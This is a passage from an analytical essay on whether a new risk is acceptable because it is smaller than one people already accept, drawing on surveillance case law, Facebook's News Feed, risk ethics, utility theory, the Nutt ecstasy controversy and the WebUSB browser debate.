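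Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, calculated how the cost of tracking someone changes with the method, based on an FBI agent's pay of about $50 an hour. Following a car unnoticed takes about five cars with an agent in each. Running each car adds $5 an hour, so the team costs $275 an hour. A beeper reduces the team to one car and two agents, but they still have to be on the road the whole time. With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour fitting it and another hour removing it, which costs $200, plus a service fee of about $40 a month. Agents can track a phone through its carrier without going anywhere.

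| Method | Cost of 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| One car with a beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone, through the carrier Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

The money that used to pay for following one car for four weeks would therefore pay for following 770 cars by GPS, or 6,160 Sprint phones. If the share of surveillance that police conduct without good reason stays the same, the number of people they follow without good reason rises in proportion to the total, even if no individual case is worse than before.

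These are estimates of what police could do, and police may do less. Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of equipment and, more importantly, the cost of having somebody look at the results, so a department that can afford 770 trackers may have the staff to study only twenty. Police may also choose not to use a method even if it is cheap. Still, there is some evidence of how fast they adopt a cheap method. A geofence warrant orders a company to identify the phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. According to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

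### What the courts made of it

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a warrant if tracking counts as a "search". In the Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012), the police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. The majority ruled against them on the narrow ground that attaching the device was a trespass. But five of the nine justices, in two separate opinions, also objected to the length of the monitoring.

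Justice Alito's opinion explained why the old freedom of the police to follow a car did not settle the matter. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Watching somebody for weeks was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and people could reasonably expect that the police would not do it in most investigations. On this view, people had accepted police surveillance at the rate its cost allowed. No law had set that limit, and a defender who compares one GPS device with one patrol car would not notice that GPS had removed it.

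Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule that judges could apply, under which a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the previous one did. Over 28 days, using a beeper is only about 2.6 times cheaper than following someone with five cars, so it passes, while GPS is nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper and fails. This matches how the Supreme Court treated the two devices, but that is weak support for the rule because Bankston and Soltani derived it from those cases. They also admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

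"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" concluded in 2014 that tracking a phone through its carrier should trigger constitutional protection, however short the tracking was. Two later Supreme Court cases provide a better test of this conclusion. The Court agreed about a week of phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), and about two hours of a phone's location in *Chatrie*. It adopted no cost ratio in either case, though the *Carpenter* opinion stresses how easy and cheap phone tracking is compared with older methods.

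Timothy Carpenter was a suspect in a series of shop robberies. Prosecutors obtained 12,898 records of his phone's location over 127 days, about 101 a day. The government argued, among other things, that these records were less precise than GPS, since each one placed the phone only within a wedge-shaped area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. That comparison is accurate for a single record, but the Supreme Court answered that the case was about "a detailed chronicle" of a person's movements, not their location at one moment. The many imprecise records, combined with other information, had let prosecutors place Carpenter near four of the robberies.

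*Chatrie* is a reason not to rely on rate alone, because a single use can be objectionable however rarely it happens. The government argued that two hours of location data reveal too little for obtaining them to count as a search. Justice Alito, who had objected to the four weeks of tracking in *Jones*, dissented partly because he thought two hours too short. The Supreme Court refused to set a minimum. It said that two hours are enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer, and that an officer who opens a front door a crack has still searched the house. However, the Court noted that the police could choose any two hours from a record that covered everything, and they had that choice only because the phone had been recording all along.

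These rulings all let police keep using the technology but generally require a warrant, which restores some of the effort that the technology saved.

### Population

All the older methods required the police to choose somebody to follow. Phone records removed that step, because carriers keep them for all of the roughly 400 million devices in the United States, for up to five years. An investigator can now reconstruct where a person went in a month when nobody suspected them of anything. The *Carpenter* opinion says this capability "runs against everyone", and that only the few people without phones escape it.

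Bankston and Soltani quote a judge, Richard Posner, who had noticed this problem earlier. He thought it was too early to rule out court review of mass vehicle tracking on the grounds that it was merely an efficient alternative to hiring another ten million police officers to tail every vehicle in the country. People had accepted that an officer might follow a suspect, which most of them saw as a risk to somebody else, but they had never accepted ten million officers following every vehicle.

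*Chatrie* shows the change in a single investigation. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police had no suspect. Their warrant covered a circle with a 150-metre radius, which included a church. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 people who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements inside and outside the circle, including trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. Finally, the police asked for three names, one of which was Okello Chatrie's. Officers tailing the robber would have learned about his movements, but with this method they also learned about people whose only connection with the crime was being nearby.

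A defender can reply that those bystanders benefit when the police catch armed robbers, and that most of the bystanders stayed anonymous. Both points are reasonable, and a judge might decide that the intrusion was worth it. But that decision would weigh the bystanders' loss against the benefit of solving the crime. The fact that police could always follow a suspect is irrelevant to that comparison, because it concerns suspects rather than bystanders.

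A wider population can also change the other terms in the formula. Suppose a browser hides USB access behind an experimental setting. The people who switch it on are mostly programmers who know what a USB connection can do, and few of them fall for a hostile prompt. If the browser maker then switches it on for everyone, N rises, and s probably rises too, because the new users include children, people in a hurry and people who click "Allow" just to dismiss the prompt. More targets may also attract more attackers, which would raise h. The feature's safety record among the early users is therefore poor evidence of how safe it will be for everyone else.

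### Initiator

The initiator is whoever or whatever starts an exposure. It is not a separate term in the formula, but it affects several of the terms. When someone searches for a label-maker, most of what they find is legitimate, and an attacker has to reach them through that search, perhaps with a fake download page. If websites can start the request, an attacker can prompt every visitor to a page without waiting for anyone to go looking.

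If this raises the hostile share of prompts in the invented table from 0.001 to 0.01, the total goes from $4 million to $40 million a year, forty times the total for installed programs. (The extra prompts would also raise r from 20 to about 20.2, a negligible change.) The expected loss per use rises to 2 cents, still one twenty-fifth of the loss for an installation, so a defender could still truthfully say that each prompt is much safer. Here the initiator changes the size of the risk, whereas Starr's claim that people tolerate more risk when it is voluntary concerned their attitude to it.

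A well-known example is Facebook's News Feed, introduced in September 2006. Until then, anyone who wanted to know whether a friend had ended a relationship, joined a group or posted pictures had to visit the friend's profile. The News Feed gathered these changes and delivered them to the user's friends. Thousands of users joined a Facebook group to protest, and students called the feature "stalkerish", according to *Facebook Stalking* (2008), a post on Harvard University's blog network.

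The obvious defence of the feed was that it revealed nothing new. In *Facebook’s Privacy Trainwreck*, the researcher danah boyd (2008) accepts that people could already find the information if they made the effort, but concludes that users were disturbed mainly by a sense of exposure and invasion. She had put it more strongly at the time: Joho the Blog's *danah on Facebook and privacy* (2006) lists among her points that privacy is an experience people have, not a state of data.

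Michael Zimmer, then a doctoral candidate at New York University, gave a reason for the complaint that does not depend on users' feelings, which a sceptic might expect to pass. He wrote that users knew the information was out there, but now Facebook automatically highlighted each change and sent it to tens, hundreds or thousands of others. This changed r, as an invented example shows. A user with 200 friends marks herself as single, and perhaps five of them would have visited her profile that week. With the feed, all 200 receive the news, forty times as many, although each friend who reads it learns exactly what a visit to the profile would have shown.

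Boyd's account of privacy in The Nation's *About Facebook* fits this better than an account based on experience. She argues that information can be private even when some people know it, as long as "the knowing is limited and controlled". The user with 200 friends had never kept her relationship secret. She had relied, probably without thinking about it, on most people not bothering to check, much as drivers had relied on surveillance teams being expensive.

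*Facebook Stalking* reports that people got used to the News Feed after the protest, and that two years later it was hard to imagine Facebook without it. A defender of new features can fairly cite this as a case where the critics' alarm did not last. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Facebook had responded to the protest with privacy features and finer controls, so the feed people got used to was not quite the one they had objected to. People may also adapt by posting less, and getting used to a feature is closer to tolerating it than to consenting to it.

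### When software starts the exposure

Sometimes no person starts an exposure. In *Carpenter*, the government's main argument was the third-party doctrine, which holds that a person who hands information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it to the police. The Court set out this rule in two cases in the 1970s, one about bank records and the other about the numbers a man had dialled from a landline. The doctrine is the legal version of line 1, and in the telephone case the Court used the words "assumed the risk".

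The argument had some force for dialled numbers. A caller chooses a number and knows that the telephone company needs it to connect the call. A mobile phone contacts the network several times a minute whenever it has a signal, even while its owner is asleep. The Supreme Court reasoned that the phone creates records of these contacts without any act by the user beyond switching it on, and that carrying one is indispensable to modern life. It concluded that users had "in no meaningful sense" assumed the risk of handing over a full account of their movements.

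The Google service in *Chatrie*, called Location History, was a harder case because users did have to turn it on. The government called it an "optional add-on", and over 500 million people had chosen it. Once turned on, it recorded the phone's location about every two minutes, or 720 times a day, whether or not the owner was using the phone. It continued even if the owner deleted the app they had used to turn it on. If someone turned it on and forgot about it, the service would have made about 263,000 records within a year. Google did not tell users in the prompt how often the service would record their location, and often warned them that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The Supreme Court held that users had not knowingly accepted the risk of sharing all their movements.

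The same thing can happen with any permission that a browser or phone remembers. The number of times users clicked "Allow" is a count of decisions, and each decision may lead to many exposures. If one capability requires permission every time and another only once, comparing them "per use" is misleading unless both sides specify whether a use is a click or an access.

### Which differences count

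Defenders can reasonably complain that any two capabilities differ somehow. If critics can reject every comparison by pointing to a difference, no comparison will ever succeed, and people who simply dislike new features will always have an objection.

The formula suggests that a difference matters to line 2 only if it changes N, r, h, s or L, or changes who bears the loss. A website's printing feature runs in a browser tab while a program has its own window, but that alone changes none of these. Nor does the feature's newness, although it does mean that estimates of h and s rest on less evidence. If a site can ask again every time a visitor refuses, r goes up. If a hostile page can reach people who own no label printer and never wanted the feature, the loss falls on different people. A critic should be able to name the term that changes and estimate roughly by how much, since a feature that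 is 250 times safer per use will not become the more dangerous one because s is a tenth higher than the defender thought.

The limit also applies to defenders, and often helps them. If a browser makes the visitor choose one device from a list, a hostile page gets access only to that device, which lowers L. A new feature may also reduce the harm done by the old one, if people who can print from a website stop installing programs to do it. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. The phones still record where their owners go, but Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data, which police used to get the records of everyone near a crime scene.

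Two capabilities can often be compared without putting a price on what people lose. This partly answers the objection that the limit reduces everything to quantities, when some losses, such as the privacy of a hospital visit, have no price. If a GPS device and a surveillance team reveal about the same thing about each person followed, L is roughly equal for both, and whichever lets the police follow more people does more harm. When the losses differ in kind, as with a stolen password and a revealed home address, we can't tell from the multiplication which risk is greater, and anyone who calls one capability "less risky" has to explain how they weighed the losses.

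Sometimes the old capability is no safer on any of the terms. The new one reaches no more people, reaches them no more often, involves no greater share of attackers, and does its victims less harm. A critic should then accept line 2 and turn to the rule in line 3.

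## Why a smaller risk does not inherit acceptance

Suppose the defender is right that users knowingly agreed to installed programs, and that a website's access to the printer is less risky by every term in the formula. Only line 3 is then still in dispute, the rule that anything less risky than something users accepted is acceptable.

Ordinary dealings make the rule somewhat plausible. Someone who would lend a neighbour $100 would presumably lend her $50 instead, if the purpose and the prospect of repayment were the same. But the lender may sensibly refuse if the neighbour has already borrowed the $100 and wants another $50, or if a stranger wants the $50. The USB feature is closer to these last two cases, because people will keep running installed programs after websites get access to the printer.

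### People accept options

Hansson objected to the sheer size fallacy partly because people accept a risk together with its benefits. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues had already built *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, around this observation, and they published the book *Acceptable Risk* the next year. They treat deciding whether a risk is acceptable as a choice between options, each with its own benefits, costs and dangers. The best option depends on the alternatives, so no single level of risk is acceptable in every situation.

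Hansson's example of such a choice, in the catalogue of fallacies that Curry reproduces, is whether to accept a pesticide. Someone making that choice should compare the pesticide with others that could replace it and with ways of protecting the crop without pesticides.

Whether people accept a risk depends on the alternatives, even when two options do the same job. Nineteenth-century surgical patients accepted chloroform, which occasionally stopped the heart, because an operation without an anaesthetic was worse. No hospital today would buy an anaesthetic that killed half as many patients as chloroform did, because modern anaesthetics are far safer.

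Line 3 can also fail because the benefits differ. In the invented table of installed programs and website prompts, programs cost each person a dollar a year and prompts cost 4 cents. If a label-making program saves its owner $30 worth of time, it is worth the dollar. If the website feature saves her only one more cent's worth of time because she already has the program, it is not worth the 4 cents.

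A defender can repair the rule by adding two premises. The first is that the new capability, Y, does as much good as the accepted one, X. The second is that the alternatives to Y are no better than the alternatives to X were. If both are true, whatever made X worth its risk makes Y worth its smaller one. This is a good argument, and nobody has to measure the benefit to use it. But both premises are factual claims that the defender has to support. The second is often false for new software, because the program users accepted earlier may itself be one of the alternatives.

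### Who bears the risk

Fischhoff (1994), in an article also called *Acceptable Risk*, adds that nobody should settle whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. Line 3 leaves out those views because it compares only the size of the two risks.

In an example from Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the option with the smaller total risk may be the less acceptable one. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion. Or she can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if she sends the repairman and 10 if she releases the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending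 him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

Many people would disagree and send the repairman. Suppose the neighbours had agreed years ago, for good money, to put up with an occasional release of gas. Sending the repairman is less risky than something people accepted, so by line 3 it is acceptable. Even those who would send him should find this a strange reason, because he was not part of the neighbours' agreement.

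Hansson's alternative starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions. He then looks for the conditions that override this right, and rejects four candidates on the way to his answer:

1. The risk brings a greater benefit to somebody. This would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people who live elsewhere.
2. The risk brings a greater benefit to the person exposed. This would stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's driving does a pedestrian no good.
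3. As in 2, or the person belongs to a system in which several people are exposed to the same risk, and she gains from it overall. This permits driving, because she may drive too, but people can trade only one kind of risk for the same kind.
4. The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. People can now trade different risks. One person lives near a factory whose product she never buys, while its customers live near the factory that supplies her. But the condition also permits a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

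His own condition, which adds fairness to the fourth, is that a person may be exposed to a risk only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He calls this proposal preliminary, and it is vague about what share of the advantages is fair.

This helps the defender of the USB feature in one respect. If a critic complains that people who own no label printer bear nearly all the risk of printer access, the defender can answer that a browser is the sort of system Hansson describes. One person prints labels from a website, another plays games with a controller, and each puts up with the risk from the other's feature. This defence is respectable, but someone who only reads the news and writes email may bear the risk of every feature and use none of them. To meet Hansson's condition, the defender would have to show that the whole arrangement leaves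 her better off and treats her fairly, and the danger of installed programs is irrelevant to that.

### The argument in reverse

Line 3 combines the claim that whatever users accepted is acceptable with the claim that anything less risky than something acceptable is also acceptable. The second claim implies that anything riskier than something unacceptable is also unacceptable.

Line 3 therefore leaves open the same choice as the demand for consistency did. A critic who is certain that strangers' web pages should not control hardware can agree that installed programs are worse, and conclude that installing them should be harder. (Critics of hardware access for websites have argued in this way.)

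Sometimes the risk people already accepted should itself be eliminated. American families painted their homes with lead paint for decades. In 1960, a manufacturer could have defended another poisonous coating as less harmful than lead paint, and a critic could have correctly answered that lead paint should not be on nursery walls. The United States banned lead paint in homes in 1978.

Defenders fairly reply that a sensible person can be much surer that installed programs should stay than that the new feature should be refused. People have used installed programs for decades and know what they get from them, whereas the critic's verdict on the feature may be little more than a hunch. Unlike refusing a new feature, withdrawing programs would also disrupt the work of everyone who depends on them.

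But this answer weakens the case for the new feature. If programs should stay because people depend on them, that reason does not apply to a feature nobody depends on yet. Similarly, a family that has already built its house on a flood plain has reasons to stay that a family still choosing a plot does not have.

Critics shouldn't rely too heavily on the reversal either. It works only against someone who believes the rule, and anyone who rejects the rule must reject it in both directions. Using the reversal as an independent reason to restrict programs commits the converse sheer size fallacy.

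### Small risks add up

Suppose users accepted a capability that gives an attacker a 2% chance per year of breaking into their computer, and a browser maker then proposes another with a 1% chance. If a new capability is justified whenever it is less risky than one users already accepted, this proposal passes, and so does every later one at 1%. The rule compares each proposal with the same accepted capability and doesn't account for how many others have already passed.

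If the new capabilities are independent, so that a break-in through one makes a break-in through another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one break-in through *n* of them in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

For three capabilities this is 2.97%, already more than the capability users accepted. For ten it is 9.6%, and for fifty 39.5%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* warns against making it casually. If each of two safety valves has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both will fail is 1 in 250,000 only if the failures are independent. But poor maintenance may damage both valves, or the same heat may jam them. Browser features are connected in a similar way, because a single trick that makes people click "Allow" could open many of them at once.

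The following table gives the chance of at least one break-in per year under three assumptions, when each capability carries a 1% risk.

| New capabilities | All fail together or not at all | Independent | Never two in the same year | Expected break-ins per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% | 0.5 |

Under the first assumption, a bad year would bring fifty break-ins together, so the assumption is less reassuring than it looks. The expected number of break-ins is the same under all three assumptions, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. A defender who measures risk by expected loss therefore can't cite dependence as a reason not to add the risks.

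Benefits add up as well. If somebody has checked that each of fifty features is worth its 1% risk, then all fifty are probably worth having, even with a 39.5% chance of trouble. Line 3 lets every feature through without that check. The argument from benefits also becomes weaker as the total risk grows, since a person may be able to recover from one break-in a decade but not from one every other year.

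Another reply is to limit the total risk, so that all the new capabilities together must stay below the risk of X. Under a 2% limit, the third capability would fail. This would stop the accumulation, but somebody would have to keep the tally and prevent each newly accepted risk from raising the limit.

A defender may say instead that some risks, which risk analysts call *de minimis*, are too small to count. Hansson reports that the limits most often proposed for a risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. A threshold is attractive because nobody has time to weigh every risk, but Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that such a threshold either requires people to ignore things they should not, such as the certain death of a person, or is too hard for ordinary people with limited time and information to apply.

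A risk threshold can permit a certain death. A machine that killed one person chosen at random from ten million would expose each of them to a risk of 1 in 10,000,000, which is below either limit, yet someone would be sure to die. Adding the risks together before applying the threshold would avoid this, but the person deciding would have to know all the other risks to include, and a user looking at a single permission prompt doesn't know them.

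A lack of observed harm seldom shows that a risk is below such a limit, because harm can go undetected, as in Hansson's lung cancer example. By his rule of thumb, if a common disease kills one person in ten, an extra lifetime risk of 1 in 100, a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 limit, could go unnoticed.

### When an existing risk makes another worse

The existing risk has so far merely failed to help the defender. It can also be a reason against the new one.

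Take a woman with wealth of 100, in thousands of dollars, and suppose her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth. (Utility is economists' measure of how much an outcome is worth to a person. With a logarithm, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so losing 10 hurts her more than gaining 10 would please her.) Someone offers her a coin toss that pays 12 if she wins and costs 10 if she loses. Her expected utility is

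with the toss: ½ ln 112 + ½ ln 90 = 4.609

without it: ln 100 = 4.605

so she takes the bet. Now suppose she is also waiting for the result of a lawsuit, which is equally likely to bring her 60 or cost her 60 and has nothing to do with the coin. Her figures become

with the toss: ¼ (ln 172 + ln 150 + ln 52 + ln 30) = 4.378

without it: ½ ln 160 + ½ ln 40 = 4.382

and she declines. The coin toss is the same as before and much smaller than the lawsuit, but the lawsuit has turned it into a bad bet.

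The reason is that the value of the toss depends on wealth. With logarithmic utility, a person with wealth *w* gains from the toss when (w + 12)(w − 10) > w², which means w > 60. If the woman wins her case, she will have 160, and the toss will have been a good idea. If she loses, she will have 40, and losing another 10 would take a quarter of that. She has to decide before she knows the outcome of the case, and the toss would hurt her at 40 about three times as much as it would help her at 160.

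In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) call a risk-averse person risk vulnerable if adding an unfair background risk to her wealth makes her more cautious about every other independent risk. A background risk is one she has to live with whatever she decides, and it is unfair if it gives her no gain on average. Gollier and Pratt prove that risk vulnerability is equivalent to the condition that an unfair risk can never make an undesirable independent risk desirable. So a large unfair background risk never gives such a person a reason to take a small independent gamble she would otherwise refuse.

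Whether someone is risk vulnerable depends on the shape of her utility function *u*. Economists measure her caution at a given level of wealth *w* by her absolute risk aversion, r = −u″/u′. Gollier and Pratt show that if *r* falls as wealth rises, r″ ≥ r′r is enough to make her risk vulnerable. For logarithmic utility, r is 1/w, so r″ is 2/w³ and r′r is −1/w³, and the condition holds at every level of wealth.

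Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Proper Risk Aversion*, had studied a more demanding condition, under which an undesirable lottery can never make another independent, undesirable lottery desirable. It is more demanding because it covers more background risks, including those that pay a little on average but are still undesirable to a cautious person.

Not every utility function has this property. If a person's caution doesn't depend on her wealth, as with u = −e^(−aw), an independent background risk multiplies the expected utility of all her options by the same factor, so it doesn't change what she chooses. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real people are risk vulnerable.

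In an experiment that Beaud and Willinger report in *Are People Risk Vulnerable?* (2015), participants divided money between a safe asset and a risky one, once with a background risk and once without. The background risk was neutral on average, and the stakes were substantial. The experiment found that 81% of participants were risk vulnerable. But only 47% put strictly less into the risky asset when the background risk was present, so the 81% has to include people who changed nothing. Still, the 47% who became more cautious were more than twice the 19% who did not fit the theory.

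Surveys have found similar results. *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population* (Bacon, Conte and Moffatt, 2019) compared Germans' stated willingness to take risks with stock market volatility over the previous month. People were less willing when the market was more volatile, even after allowing for the level of share prices. Akbari et al. (2023) summarise Italian data showing that households invested less in risky assets as their region's economy became more volatile. Because researchers did not assign the background risk, and volatile times also bring alarming news, these surveys cannot separate the effects of the two as cleanly as an experiment can.

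A defender can fairly object that the bet in the example was barely worth taking. If the toss paid 20 instead of 12, the woman would gain from it at any wealth above 20, so she would take it however the lawsuit might end. Similarly, a feature with a large benefit for its risk can be worth accepting even when users already face considerable other risks. The theory also concerns money, and a secret or a reputation may not behave like wealth. The example still refutes line 3 as a general rule, because the larger risk in it counts against taking the smaller one.

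### When little is left to lose

There is an exception, and it explains why the accepted-risk argument sometimes feels right. In the lawsuit example, the second loss comes on top of the first. Some losses can happen only once. Suppose an attacker already has a chance *p* of stealing a certain secret through an installed program, and a new feature would add an independent chance *q* of stealing it. The secret stays safe only if both attacks fail, so the chance of losing it is

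1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q(1 − p)

The feature adds *q*(1 − *p*) to the total risk, because it matters only when the program has not already leaked the secret. If *p* is 95% and *q* is 5%, it adds a quarter of a percentage point. Similarly, a patient whose illness has a 95% chance of killing her this year may reasonably try a drug that has an independent 10% chance of killing her, since it raises her total risk by only half a point, before counting any chance that it works.

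This result depends on *p* being close to 1, whereas line 3 only requires *p* to be greater than *q*. If *p* is 2% and *q* is 1%, the feature adds 0.98 of a percentage point, nearly all of its own risk. Few things that people contentedly keep using have a risk close to 1, so the result seldom applies to the comparators that defenders choose.

The argument also holds only if both attacks cause the same total loss. A violent former partner who learns a woman's address could do her great harm even if a criminal already has it.

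*p* can also change. Suppose a software update cuts it from 95% to 5%. A feature that seemed to add almost no risk now adds 0.95*q* instead of 0.05*q*, nineteen times as much. The feature also makes the update less useful. If *q* is 50%, the update lowers the total risk by 45 percentage points, instead of the 90 it would have without the feature. Using an existing risk to justify adding another may therefore weaken the case for fixing the first.

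### Ecstasy and horse riding

In January 2009 David Nutt, a British psychopharmacologist, published an editorial in the *Journal of Psychopharmacology* comparing the harms of horse riding, which he called "equasy", with those of the drug ecstasy. Riding had left one of his patients with permanent brain damage, and it caused about ten deaths and more than a hundred road accidents a year. Nutt estimated that riding did serious harm about once in every 350 exposures, compared with once in every 10,000 for ecstasy. By those estimates, a ride is about 29 times as likely as a dose to cause serious harm.

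The figures cover acute harm per use and leave out any long-term harm from ecstasy, so a critic could dispute line 2. But if Nutt was right about the relative danger, line 3 would make ecstasy acceptable, because British society accepts riding, which is riskier.

Accepting the risks of horse riding does not commit people to accepting ecstasy, even if ecstasy is less risky. Riders accept the risk of falls in exchange for exercise, company and sport. Ecstasy users would say that they benefit too, and a fair comparison would have to count those benefits. Few people would take ecstasy in place of riding, so its harms would add to those from riding. The comparison could also be used to argue for banning riding. Nutt made this point deadpan, observing that a ban would prevent all of riding's harm and would be easy to enforce, since it is hard to ride a horse in secret.

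The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, told Parliament in February that Nutt had trivialised the dangers of drugs, and she asked him to apologise to the families of people killed by ecstasy. That month the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which Nutt chaired, recommended moving ecstasy from Class A, the most serious legal category, to Class B, but the government refused. In October Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt over a later lecture that criticised drug policy more widely, saying that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against it.

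Nutt's editorial is better read as a demand for consistency, though his opponents treated it as a plea to accept ecstasy. He wanted to know why society tolerates some harmful activities and punishes others, and wanted officials to judge drug harms by the same kind of evidence they would use elsewhere. The council's recommendation of Class B fits this reading, since possessing a Class B drug could still bring up to five years in prison.

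In his talk on the myths of risk, Hansson argues against the idea that every part of society should decide about safety by the same standard. Workplace safety is tied to labour law, and breast cancer screening to the organisation of preventive medicine, so a single calculation for all of them would miss much of what matters in each. Drug laws are likewise tied to policing, addiction treatment and organised crime, while riding is not. These differences are a good reason to expect different answers for ecstasy and horses, but we can still compare the two, because somebody has to be able to name the differences that justify treating them differently.

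In his book *Drugs Without the Hot Air*, Nutt recalls Smith telling him that he could not compare a legal activity with an illegal one. When he pressed her, she said that ecstasy was illegal because it was harmful. If he remembers the conversation correctly, her reasoning was circular, because he was trying to compare the harms. She could have pointed to a better difference, such as that ecstasy buyers seldom know what is in the pill. But she would then have had to consider whether the ban was partly to blame, because nobody inspects illegal drugs before they are sold.

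## The dispute over letting websites control hardware

The website that asks to control a label printer would use WebUSB, a feature Google added to Chrome in 2017. Apple and Mozilla refused to add it to their browsers. Engineers have argued publicly about WebUSB and similar features ever since, often comparing them with installed programs.

### The sandbox and the gaps in it

A browser runs a page's code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. According to Mozilla's paper on consent, a page ordinarily gets a window to draw in, restricted use of the network, and whatever the visitor types or clicks in that window. Closing the window ends nearly all of this access. Programs installed on a desktop computer usually run without a sandbox, though phones restrict their apps more.

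WebUSB makes a gap in the sandbox by letting a page exchange raw commands with a USB device. Web Serial does the same for devices with a serial port, an older and simpler connection. Chrome for Developers' *Read from and write to a serial port* gives as examples 3D printers and microcontrollers (tiny computers on a single chip), many of which now imitate a serial port over USB or Bluetooth. WebHID covers keyboards, mice and game controllers, and Web MIDI covers electronic musical instruments.

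A site has to ask to use a device through WebUSB, and the browser then shows the visitor a list from which to choose one. The site cannot use WebUSB to see what else is plugged into the computer. In *Intent to Ship*, the message that asked Chrome's engineers to approve WebUSB, Grant (2017) expected few people ever to need it because it was for unusual scientific, industrial and educational equipment. Participants in the discussion mentioned label printers as devices that an operating system might support badly.

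A colleague, Jochen Eisinger, asked whether a site once given access to a printer could print again on later visits without asking. Ordinary printing needs the user's approval every time. Grant answered that choosing a WebUSB device took three clicks or taps, compared with two for a normal print job, but agreed that the access then persisted, so the site could print again without new approval. Chrome would mark the tab while a site was using a device.

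### Hickson's answer in 2012

The argument is older than WebUSB. In November 2012 David Barrett-Kahn, writing from a Google address to a web standards mailing list, asked why web apps were held to a much higher standard than browser extensions, mobile apps and installed programs. He wrote that extensions and mobile apps asked for permission, but that it was hard to argue people were making an informed decision, and that installed programs didn't ask at all.

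Hickson (2012), who edited the HTML standard, replied that the bar should be just as high for other platforms. He added that the web's higher bar was still one of its biggest strengths, because people could follow "any random link" and, security bugs aside, expect not to be scammed. He said that anyone who installed programs as casually would end up with a computer full of malware.

The first part of this reply reverses the accepted-risk argument. The second part explains why the web needs a stricter standard even if nobody ever fixes installed programs. If someone opens 50 unfamiliar sites a week and installs five unfamiliar programs a year, they open 2,600 sites a year, or 520 for every program. The average site would then have to be 520 times safer than the average program for the two habits to be equally dangerous. People browse so freely because browsing is safe, and they would have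 to browse less if it stopped being safe.

Hickson offered little evidence. He invited Barrett-Kahn to compare the malware on Windows computers with that on Chrome OS, Google's web-based operating system, but Windows also had far more users for attackers to target. He also admitted that nobody had formally written down what the sandbox's limits should be. His reply is strongest against features that act on anyone who opens a page. WebUSB does nothing until the visitor picks a device, so following a link stays safe as long as people seldom pick one by mistake.

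### Russell's case for more capable websites

In the message, Grant had already compared WebUSB with installed software, which Grant called "often sketchy" and said had broad access to the system. The comparison became a public dispute in June 2020, when Apple said it would leave 16 web interfaces out of its Safari browser because they gave advertisers new ways to identify people, according to The Loop's *Apple declined to implement 16 Web APIs in Safari due to privacy concerns* (2020). The list included WebUSB, Web Serial, WebHID and Web MIDI.

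Alex Russell replied for the other side in *Platform Adjacency Theory* (2020). He led Project Fugu, the effort by Google, Microsoft, Intel, Samsung and others to give websites the abilities of installed programs. He wrote that Apple's and Mozilla's "posturing" about new risks was "belied by accepted extant native platform risks". ("Native" software is written for a particular operating system, and users normally install it.) Russell's sentence contains the first two lines of the accepted-risk argument but not the third. In it, he does not specify who accepted the risks of native software or what they knew about them.

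The rest of the essay makes a stronger argument than the slogan. Russell argues that software moves to the web when browsers can do most of what it needs, as email did and video calls later began to do. If browsers stop gaining abilities while computers and phones keep gaining them, developers will build elsewhere, and their users will get software that is less secure and less private than a website. On this argument, refusing WebUSB sends people to a riskier kind of hardware access. The claim is about what people will use instead of websites, so it could be true even if they had never consented to any risk.

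Russell also accuses the refusers of inconsistency. He says he will believe a browser maker's stated reasons once it ships a browser that can't download programs or link to app stores. He thinks a company that makes the device, the operating system and the browser can defend only two positions. Either no outside developer should have access to the hardware, or certain conditions make such access safe and the web can copy them. He still wants limits on which pages can use which sensors, and suggests reserving some features for web apps that people have deliberately installed, or capping the number of sites to which a user can grant a permission.

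One of his examples is a health care business that uses serial ports to deliver care at lower cost. When people raised medical uses in the debate over Web Serial, Mozilla's Tantek Çelik replied that these were, if anything, reasons to expose fewer risky features, since patients could suffer greater harm and the computers involved were more vulnerable. He was right that the stakes were higher, but his reply does not address the likelihood that a clinic that can't use a website will install a program on the same vulnerable computer.

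### Rosenthal and Leenheer

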